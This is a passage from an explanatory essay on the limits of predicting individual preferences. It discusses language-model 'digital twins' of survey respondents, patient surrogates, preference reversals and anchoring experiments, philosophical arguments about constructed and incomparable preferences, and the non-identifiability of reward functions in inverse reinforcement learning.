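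These differences don't account for all of the good results. In the new version of their paper, Park and colleagues found that twins with both an interview and survey answers were right 72.8% of the time, more than 12 percentage points better than predictions from demographics. There was no such gain in the mega-study. One reason may be that the interviews were more closely related to the questions being predicted. They contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a boss. It is less obvious how a personality test would reveal whether someone will share a particular article.

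### What the twins miss

People's answers to a question can differ because their views differ, or because the same person answers differently from one week to the next. If most of the variation came from these week-to-week changes, even a twin that captured everyone's views perfectly would have low correlations with their answers. Ahn and colleagues checked this using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then split the variance of these deviations much as in the film example.

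About 61.2% of the variance was stable from one occasion to the next. The twins explained 5.28% of the total variance, or about 9% of the stable variance. In the mega-study, where people answered each question only once, the twins explained 4.44%, which in the film example would reduce the typical error from 3 points to 2.93.

Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. Only 6.4 of its 61.2 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers than others overall, as a viewer might who rates nearly every film generously. The other 54.8 came from people departing from the average in different ways on different questions, like a generous viewer who hates musicals. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the specific ones. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the specific part, so much of it was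 measurable.

The comparison with the average is a little unfair to the twins, because calculating an average requires asking other people the question first. A language model can forecast answers to a question that nobody has answered, and in the mega-study its average forecasts correlated 0.77 with people's real averages. It could therefore be a useful source of prior beliefs about a new question, even if it does little to predict how a particular user will differ from the average.

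Replacing the model did not help much. With GPT-4.1, the share of the mega-study's variance explained rose from 0.10% for twins with no personal information to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on people's answers, made its forecasts more varied but less accurate about who would say what. The typical spread of the forecasts rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the part of the variance that came from recovering people's specific tendencies fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

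### A few facts or a long record

A predictor has at best a few demographic facts about most new users. The results from Park and colleagues show how much a long record can add to these, which depends heavily on what the predictor is forecasting.

| What researchers predicted | No personal information | Demographics | Interview and survey | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (share correct) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
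| Personality scores (average error, scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games (average error, scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

(For survey answers, the figure for no personal information comes from always choosing the most common answer. In the other two rows it comes from predicting the sample average for everyone.)

The economic games involved real money and included the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two hours of interview did not improve predictions of how people played, although their own choices were fairly consistent. The twins chose the highest-earning option more often than people did. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they will act when money or reputation is at stake. For example, a person's description of their own generosity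 can differ from how they behave with $10 in hand.

Demographics can also mislead a language model. Park and colleagues compared simulated "twins" of real people with those people and with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Twins built from an interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Bang and colleagues gave models a short profile of each person and found that party membership explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in real ones. A model told that someone is a Republican seems to give the party's standard answers, even though most real Republicans disagree with their party about something.

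A longer record can add little accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the share of correct survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Relevance may matter more than length. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), the most relevant parts of a person's record predicted their answers to personality questions nearly as well as the whole record. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), models filled in a personality questionnaire on each person's behalf. Giving the models that person's Facebook posts did not consistently improve the answers, although the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old.

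How a record is organised might also affect accuracy. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising the Stanford interviews barely reduced accuracy, while a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full transcript. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, since Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between full records and summaries.

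Some of the twins' errors have little to do with the person being predicted, and a model that reasons better than that person can predict them less accurately. Zhang and Ma ran the Twin-2K-500 tasks on several newer models. Overall accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, close to the original result, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. In one task, the best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. Every model did this, compared with 30% of people. In another, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but the twins of five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

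### Relatives who speak for patients

Close relatives know more about a person than any survey could record, and doctors often rely on them when a patient can't communicate. They may ask, for example, whether a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia would have wanted to be put on a ventilator. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published a systematic review of 16 studies that tested how accurately surrogates, the people who answer for a patient, predict the patient's wishes. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment wishes with them.

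We can't tell from the 68% how much the surrogates knew about their relatives in particular. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in one of these situations, someone who had never met them could say "refuse" every time and do slightly better than the average surrogate. The 68% should also be compared with how often patients give the same answer when they are asked again a few months later, since their own answers may change.

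In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use a survey of a large population's treatment wishes to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. The patient might, however, differ from the people who resemble them on paper. This is the reference class problem, with a person's medical treatment at stake. A family who knew their father was unconventional might reasonably object if a computer predicted his wishes from his age and religion.

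Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in 2024 to answer this objection. It would be a language model trained on a person's own writing and other personal records to estimate their treatment wishes, but they did not demonstrate that it works. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) includes clinical tools of this kind among the products marketed as faithful copies of an individual. The research on twins is a reason for caution. Emails about work and holidays may help as little in predicting a person's wishes about ventilators as personality tests did in predicting answers to the mega-study's questions.

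Researchers could test such a tool on patients who can still speak for themselves by asking them the same questions twice. They could then compare the tool's accuracy with a relative's, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and with how often patients repeat their own answers. If the tool beat the relative but not the most common answer, the result would show that relatives predict poorly, but not that the tool can predict how a patient differs from others.

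### Attraction before the first meeting

Dating services have long promised to predict whom a person will like before the two have met. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested this in a 2017 paper. In two speed-dating studies, single people filled in more than 100 measures of their traits and of what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute dates and rated their interest in each person they met. The researchers trained random forests, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict the ratings from the questionnaires.

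The study separated three reasons one person might be drawn to another: some people are attracted to almost everyone, some attract almost everyone, and some pairs particularly like each other. The models explained between 4% and 18% of the variance in how attracted people were to others in general, and between 7% and 27% of the variance in how attractive others found them. They could not predict which pairs would like each other more than these two tendencies implied.

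The digital twins showed much the same weakness. A popular dater is like a survey question that gets high answers from everyone, and a dater who likes everybody is like a respondent who gives high answers to everything. A matchmaker wants to know how one particular person will respond to another, which corresponds to the specific tendencies that the twins mostly missed. In both cases, a predictor could capture a good deal about people in general, and something about the individual, but miss what made that individual's tastes different.

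The models had only what a few hundred participants said about themselves, so the result doesn't show that attraction is unpredictable before a meeting. The questionnaires could not record how somebody laughs or whether the conversation flows. A video of each dater might contain some of that information, but the rest may not exist until the two people start talking.

### How much better could the methods get?

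At least some of what the twins missed was already in their data. Ahn and colleagues gave the same personal records to ridge regression, a simple statistical method that assigns a weight to each fact and keeps the weights small. It explained 9.00% of the variance in people's deviations in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, about two and three times as much, respectively, as the language models did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller language model on other people's interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, it got 75.2% of the survey answers right, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 without that training. Better use of existing records would therefore remove part of the error, so that part is a practical limit.

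Peng and colleagues suggest that correlations above 0.3 may be unrealistic given the kind of data they collected. They trained a standard machine learning model on the answers of up to 650 participants for each outcome, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. With only demographic information, it never exceeded 0.18. These limits apply to one method and one dataset of a few hundred people, so a larger sample or different questions might raise them.

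Asking different questions seems the more promising of the two. In Twin-2K-500, the language model recovered a substantial part of people's specific views on ten questions about government policy, worth 13.4% of the total variance, but only 0.4% on the other 29 questions. People's views were about equally stable in both sets, so a better predictor would have had more to find on the 29 questions. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them.

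A person's own earlier answer to a question was the best evidence of how they would answer it again, but a predictor lacks that answer for a new user. A system might therefore predict its regular customers well and new users poorly. For some new users, though, a friend or another company may already have the answer.

Even the 38.8% of the variance that was not stable may be predictable. Ahn and colleagues treat it as noise that no forecast could explain, which assumes it is unrelated to anything the predictor knows. The woman who would buy the blender in February but not in March may have had an expensive car repair in between. The repair would not appear in her survey answers, but it would appear in her bank records.

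## Whether there is a settled preference to predict

The woman who said in February that she would buy a $30 blender, and in March that she wouldn't, may have had no view about it until a researcher asked. She may have made up a view each time rather than changed her mind.

This possibility leads to an argument that threatens the truth of forecasts, whereas the argument from induction threatened only their certainty:

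1. A forecast is true only if there is a fact for it to match.
2. Some preferences do not exist until someone asks the person about them or the person has to choose.
3. Therefore no forecast of those preferences can be true beforehand.
4. Perfect prediction requires a true forecast of every preference, so it is impossible.

Premise 1 doesn't specify when the fact has to exist. Someone who says on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday is right if it rains on Tuesday, even if Monday is dry. Likewise, a forecaster who says that the woman will refuse the blender in March is right if she refuses it then. Some philosophers hold that statements about an undecided future are neither true nor false until the time comes, but even they would presumably agree in March that the forecaster had got it right. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of what a person already prefers than for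 forecasts of what they will say. If nobody can ever ask an unconscious patient about a ventilator, no later answer can make his daughter's guess right or wrong, so the guess can be right or wrong only if he already has a preference.

Premise 2 is largely a question for psychologists. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, thinks the evidence best fits the view that people construct their preferences when somebody asks. He compares this view with two others through a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, much as people might report their preferences with some error. Another calls them as they are, much as people might know their preferences directly. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which illustrates the view that preferences are constructed.

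### Two bets and two answers

Much of that evidence comes from experiments on preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they have to answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
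|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one. A student with a single ranking of the two bets should ask more for the one he prefers. The students chose the safer bet in 51% of the pairs, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

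Indifference doesn't explain the result, because students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because students who had chosen the long shot rarely put a higher price on the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it. The model's best fit predicted that both kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other.

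Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The students priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above what the bets were worth, and the safer bets 7 cents below. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

People still reversed their preferences when the money was real. In a small follow-up, 14 students considered each choice and each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how a series of trades could take away their winnings. The other two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. *Response-Induced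 Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment designed around thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted.

People who believe in settled preferences could say that pricing is a bad way to measure them, and some evidence supports this. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman studied people who had reversed. They offered them a sum of money, as an alternative to the bets, that lay between the prices they had put on the two bets. Suppose someone chose the safer bet but priced it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. Offered $5 or the long shot, that person would typically take the $5, despite having refused to sell the long shot for less than $6. Only 10% of the people who reversed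 made choices that contradicted one another. The other 90% made choices consistent with a single ranking, but their prices didn't match it.

However, choosing can distort answers too. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which procedure measures what people really want, because choosing may lead people to overweight the most important feature, or filling in a number may lead them to underweight it.

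Preference reversals show that at least one procedure fails to measure a settled ranking, but they don't show that there is none. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preference to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for forty years probably doesn't have to construct a preference for it.

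### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

People can also give unstable answers about familiar products. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Each answer had some chance of leading to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be honest.

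Students with high numbers offered more for every product. Those in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. A number that influences a later answer in this way is called an anchor.

The students may not have known how good the products were, so the researchers also tested something people could sample in full, an unpleasant high-pitched sound. They played it to 132 people and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. Some first had to say whether they would accept 10 cents, and others whether they would accept 50 cents. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60 cents. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone knew what the sound was like.

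Later experiments found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, with some different products, and could not reproduce the result. It also found no anchoring when people priced lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate overall correlation of 0.27 between anchors and prices. The correlation was lower when people knew that the anchor was random, and higher when the anchor had some relevance to the product, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid.

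| Study | Task | Correlation between random anchor and price |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Buying six products | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Selling six products | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Buying six products | Close to zero |
| Li and colleagues | Average of 23 studies | 0.21 |

A post on Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, defends the original findings. It points out that in a failed replication of the sound experiment, the anchor's effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. It also notes that one of the bloggers repeats the product experiment with his students every year.

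The average from Li and colleagues seems the best guide to the size of the effect, though it may be slightly too high if small studies with weak results went unpublished. A correlation of 0.21 means that a random anchor accounts for about 4% of the variance in people's prices. Most of the variance must therefore come from other factors, probably including how much each person wants the product. Still, if social security digits make any difference, at least some people did not have an exact price in mind.

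Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper would certainly pay $5 for a bottle of wine and would certainly not pay more than $30. She already has a preference to buy it at $4 and to refuse it at $50, so a forecast can match those preferences. At $25 she may not yet have a preference to predict, and an irrelevant number could determine whether she buys.

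Anchors seem not to affect some rankings. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, regardless of their social security numbers. In another experiment, people ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. An anchor that changed their price for the sound did not change its rank.

A price ranks a product against money, so if prices are arbitrary, some rankings are too. Anchors can also affect a ranking that involves no money. Ariely and colleagues gave people a choice between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with it for 82 seconds, on average, to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would put up with it for 162 seconds. If the sound lasted two minutes,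 a typical person in the first group would therefore prefer the drink, while a typical person in the second would prefer the sound.

### Options a person cannot rank

If the shopper cannot say whether she would rather have the wine or $15, raising the offer to $16 probably won't help her decide, even though she certainly prefers $16 to $15. If she were exactly indifferent between the wine and $15, the extra dollar should be enough to make her take the money.

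Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a version of it in a 2002 paper, *The Possibility of Parity*, about someone comparing the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of jasmine tea. The person finds neither better than the other. A slightly more fragrant cup of tea would taste better than the original tea, but it would not taste better than the coffee. Write *C* for the coffee, *T* for the tea, *T*⁺ for the improved tea, ≻ for "better than" and ∼ for "exactly as good as". Equality would require that

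$$T^{+} \succ T \ \text{ and } \ T \sim C \quad \Rightarrow \quad T^{+} \succ C.$$

Since the improved tea is not better than the coffee, the original tea and the coffee cannot be exactly equal. If a person's preferences follow the same pattern, their ranking is incomplete.

Joseph Raz took such cases to show that some options cannot be compared. Chang argues that they can be compared, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. She starts with Mozart and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. Chang thinks that no small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The weak point is that small steps can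 add up, just as adding enough hairs to a bald head makes it no longer bald, even though no single hair seems to make the difference.

John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, so there is sometimes no definite answer to whether one option is better than another. A simpler explanation is that one of the drinks is better, or they are equal, and the person can't tell which of these is true. Chang doubts this for tastes, because someone who has just tried both drinks seems well placed to know. Her reason is plausible for drinks but less so for a choice between two careers.

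If the person has a preference but can't tell what it is, a forecast can still be correct, and a good enough predictor might identify the preference before the person does. If the options are incomparable or on a par, the correct forecast is that the person has no ranking, as with the pyramids and the panda. Incomplete preferences alone therefore don't make perfect prediction impossible, but a predictor that always names a favourite will sometimes be wrong. Vagueness is a harder problem, because in a borderline case there may be no definite answer even about whether the person has a ranking.

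A person who doesn't rank one option above another may still have to choose, and the choice can be predictable. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until they judged them equally good. One pair was two baseball players, one with a better batting average and the other with more home runs. When the same people later had to choose, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important feature. A forecaster who knew this could predict the choice better than chance, but not by discovering an existing preference, since they had judged the players equally good.

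### Experiences that change what a person wants

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses preferences that a person cannot foresee. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent Asian fruit, cannot know what it will be like until she tries it. Other experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's main example is having a child. She compares it to being offered the chance to become a vampire, where all existing vampires say they love it but no human can imagine what it is like.

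Paul's target is a common picture of rational choice, in which people imagine how each option would be for them and pick the best:

1. To choose in this way, a person must know what each outcome would be like for her.
2. She cannot know what having a child would be like for her until she has one.
3. Having a child may also change the preferences by which she would judge the outcome.
4. Therefore she cannot choose rationally in this way whether to have a child.

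Paul argues that a person can learn from parents and surveys how parents generally feel, but not how she would feel as a parent, and that deciding purely on such evidence would leave out her own point of view. Paul suggests that people can instead choose an experience like parenthood to discover what it is like and who they will become.

Premise 2 concerns what people can know about themselves, so it doesn't rule out that someone else could know. Whether someone will like durian may depend on her sense of smell and the foods she grew up with, which a predictor could study before she tastes it. Her sister might be right that she will love being a mother, even if she finds this impossible to believe. Paul's point about surveys is partly the reference class problem, which better evidence about the individual could reduce.

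The third premise is closer to the argument about missing facts. Suppose a woman now prefers not to have children but would be glad of a child if she had one. Her preference as a parent does not yet exist. A forecast of that preference can match how she comes to feel if she has a child. If she never has one, the forecast can be true only if there is a fact about how she would have felt. Even if a predictor knew both her present preference and her later one, that would not determine which she ought to act on.

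### Buchanan's omniscient designer

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, the economist James Buchanan (1982) argued that even a designer who knew everything could not know some choices in advance. He was responding to an essay by Norman Barry about order that nobody plans, such as the pattern of prices and purchases in a market. Liberty Fund's *James Buchanan on "process" and the market order (1982)* reprints part of his short note.

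Barry had written that such patterns look like the work of an all-knowing designer. Economists often say, similarly, that a designer who knew everyone's utilities and circumstances could work out what people would buy and sell, and then hand out the goods directly. In their view, real planners fail only because they lack this information, which would make the limit a practical one.

Buchanan thinks this misdescribes the people in the market. His argument can be set out as follows:

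1. People do not enter a market with complete utilities that already determine what they will choose.
2. Economists can describe the choices afterwards as if people had been maximising some set of utilities, but the process of choosing generates those utilities.
3. Until they enter the process, people do not know what they will choose.
4. Therefore an omniscient designer cannot know either, and cannot reproduce the result.

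For example, suppose a man goes to a flea market with $40 and no plans. He haggles over a lamp, loses it to another customer and spends the money on a typewriter. Afterwards, an economist could assign utilities that made the typewriter his best remaining option. In Buchanan's view, those utilities need not have described anything about the man when he arrived.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. People often do not know things about themselves that others know, and the students who priced the long shots presumably did not expect to contradict their own choices. Step 4 needs the stronger claim that nothing about the man or the market settled his choice beforehand. If that is true, there was no fact that morning about what he would buy, so a designer could know every fact and still not know his choice.

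Buchanan writes that the designer's ignorance follows "unless, of course, we are to preclude individual freedom of will." He assumes that a free choice could not be settled in advance, which many philosophers dispute. Without that assumption, his note shows only that a designer would need to know how people form preferences as well as which ones they already have.

### Predicting how someone will make up their mind

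This suggests the main reply to the argument, which is that people may construct preferences in a regular way. If so, a predictor could work out what someone would say under a stated procedure even if they have no view yet. For example, it could correctly predict that someone will take the safer of two bets if she has to choose, and ask a higher price for the long shot if she has to price them, even if she has no settled preference between the two.

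The research on reversals supports the reply. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected reversals before they ran their first experiment, because earlier work had suggested that payoffs drive prices and odds drive choices. They later tested 49 pairs of bets. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet carried it. The relative size of the prizes had almost no connection with people's choices, but it did affect which bet they priced higher.

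Constructed answers can even be easier to predict than others. In the first experiment, a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual students could have made these forecasts:

| What the students had to do | Best forecast for everyone | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two bets | The safer bet | 51% |
| Price each bet separately | A higher price for the long shot | 88% |

The students' choices seem more likely than their prices to reflect a settled preference, yet a forecaster would predict the choices little better than a coin toss. Their prices were alike because they shared a pricing habit.

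These regularities hold across groups, however, and leave open whether anything fixes each person's answer in advance. Nobody could have used them to tell which students would price the safer bet higher. The reply also assumes that there is a fact about what a person would say under a procedure they never face. This is plausible in many cases, just as a sugar lump can be soluble without ever touching water. But if some answers are open until the moment of choice, there may be no such fact about them.

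If people construct their preferences in a regular enough way when asked, perfect prediction remains possible, because every forecast has an answer to match. But that answer would depend on how the question was asked. A complete forecast would have to include how the person would rank each pair of options when choosing, when pricing and after seeing any of countless anchors.

When every reasonable procedure gives the same result, we can still say what the person prefers without mentioning a procedure. The keyboard and the trackball are probably an example, and the high retest consistency of many survey answers suggests there are plenty of others.

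When procedures disagree about what people prefer, those who learn to be consistent through practice or reflection have not necessarily discovered what they wanted all along. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But consistency can also grow from an arbitrary first answer. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, people priced three equally unpleasant sounds after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three amounts, yet those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. Their first answer had become the standard for the later ones. Someone who saw only the later answers might mistake their consistency for a preference that people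 had before the experiment.

If people have no answer that is independent of how they are asked, whoever asks the question partly shapes the answer. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic drew this conclusion in 1993 about surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect the environment. They compared the designers of such surveys to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same problem about doctors who explain treatments. If a patient forms a preference while the doctor describes the options, the doctor is helping to construct it, and MacLean thinks doctors should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient.

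Such a doctor can at least discuss the choice with a patient who is awake. Suppose an unconscious man would have chosen surgery if offered two treatments side by side, but would have rated the other treatment higher if he had considered each one alone. A program could predict both answers correctly, and his family would still not know which treatment he wanted.

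## Whether behaviour can reveal a preference uniquely

Even if the unconscious man had a settled preference between the two treatments, his family would have to infer it from what he had said and done, and more than one preference might fit all of that. A preference is identifiable if the available observations fit only one hypothesis about it. If several hypotheses fit equally well, more observations of the same kind won't help anyone choose between them.

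Even a single repeated choice can be consistent with several different preferences. Omar goes to the same café every day, and whenever it offers apple tart and fruit salad, he takes the tart. He may prefer the tart and reliably choose what he prefers. He may prefer the fruit salad but give in to the smell of pastry every time. Or he may have ordered the tart on his first visit and repeated the order out of habit, without preferring either.

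Suppose an observer starts by giving these hypotheses probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. All of them predict the tart every time, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. For the first two:

$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid D)}{p(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid h_1)}{p(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)} = 1 \times \frac{0.80}{0.15}$$

After a thousand tarts, the observer still thinks it 80% likely that Omar prefers tart, exactly as before the first one.

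A different kind of observation might help. If Omar orders fruit salad whenever he phones ahead, the smell of pastry seems to be why he orders tart in the shop. But someone who thinks he prefers tart could reply that his phone orders are the mistaken ones, perhaps because he wants to sound healthy to whoever answers.

### Wants and ways of deciding

A reply of this kind is always available, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person using two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner *p* is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy *π*, which is what the person would do in every situation:

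$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer in their proof knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will do. But for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to *π*, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs *π*. So Omar's behaviour is compatible with his loving tart, hating it or not caring about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone does to help a person, the result is very bad under at least one of the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour. Under that function, the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

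A planner that ignores what Omar wants seems contrived, and scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Some absurd descriptions of Omar turn out to be very simple:

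| What Omar wants | How he decides | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Follows his policy regardless | Pure habit |
| Exactly what he does | Takes the action he wants most | No mistakes, ever |
| Anything except what he does | Takes the action he wants least | Nothing but mistakes |

A program for any planner and reward function that fit Omar's behaviour is almost a program for the behaviour itself, since it only has to apply one to the other. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. All the pairs in the table come from taking the policy and adding a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. If *K* is complexity and *c* is a small constant, the pure-habit pair satisfies

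$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behaviour, where *p*<sub>π</sub> is the planner that always follows the policy and 0 is the reward function that values everything equally.

A sensible description of Omar would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes the price he would pay for wine, and how much of that change is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail goes beyond what the policy contains, because people disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's view can change with the order of the questions. They offer this part as a conjecture. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to express the sensible description in a single symbol.

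Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity isn't enough to determine what Omar wants. Suppose we reverse both parts of the sensible description, so that he wants the opposite of everything he really wants and his planner reverses every want before acting on it. His behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The problem remains if we count the program's running time as well as its length.

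### When people choose perfectly

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the person never makes mistakes, or on a slightly weaker one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the function that gives every action zero reward, because all policies are then equally good.

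Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, for instance. Other differences stay hidden only as long as circumstances stay the same. Suppose Mia can have a free glass of water or press a button on a faulty machine, which gives her coffee half the time and tea the other half. She always presses the button. Here are two sets of rewards that fit, with invented numbers:

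| | Coffee | Tea | Water | Average from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia loves coffee | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Mia loves tea | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

An engineer then repairs the machine so that it gives only coffee. If Mia loves coffee, she will keep pressing the button, but if she loves tea, she will switch to water. Nobody could have predicted which she would do from her choices before the repair.

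*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If a new environment changes the odds of an action's outcomes, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result assumes that rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, as Mia's do.

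Skalse and colleagues also work out what different kinds of evidence would leave open even with unlimited data. Surprisingly, someone who makes mistakes can reveal more than someone who never does. Suppose Anna chooses between a thriller and a comedy many times, and that the probability of her taking the thriller depends on the films' utilities:

$$P(\text{thriller}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{thriller}}}}{e^{u_{\text{thriller}}} + e^{u_{\text{comedy}}}}$$

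If Anna takes the thriller 73% of the time, its utility is 1 higher than the comedy's, and if she takes it 88% of the time, it is 2 higher. Someone who never made mistakes would take the thriller every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only which film they prefer, not by how much. The calculation works only if Anna's mistakes follow this exact formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models perfectly.

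Observing someone in more than one environment can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if a person's choices follow a known pattern of randomness, observing them in two sufficiently different environments with the same rewards can resolve the ambiguity. Mia's behaviour before and after the repair would then show whether she loves coffee or tea. But if her way of deciding is unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to all the environments together, and she could be choosing badly in every one of them.

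### What people believe

The example also depends on Mia knowing what the machine does. If she thought it always gave coffee, her pressing the button would be no evidence that she would accept an even chance of tea.

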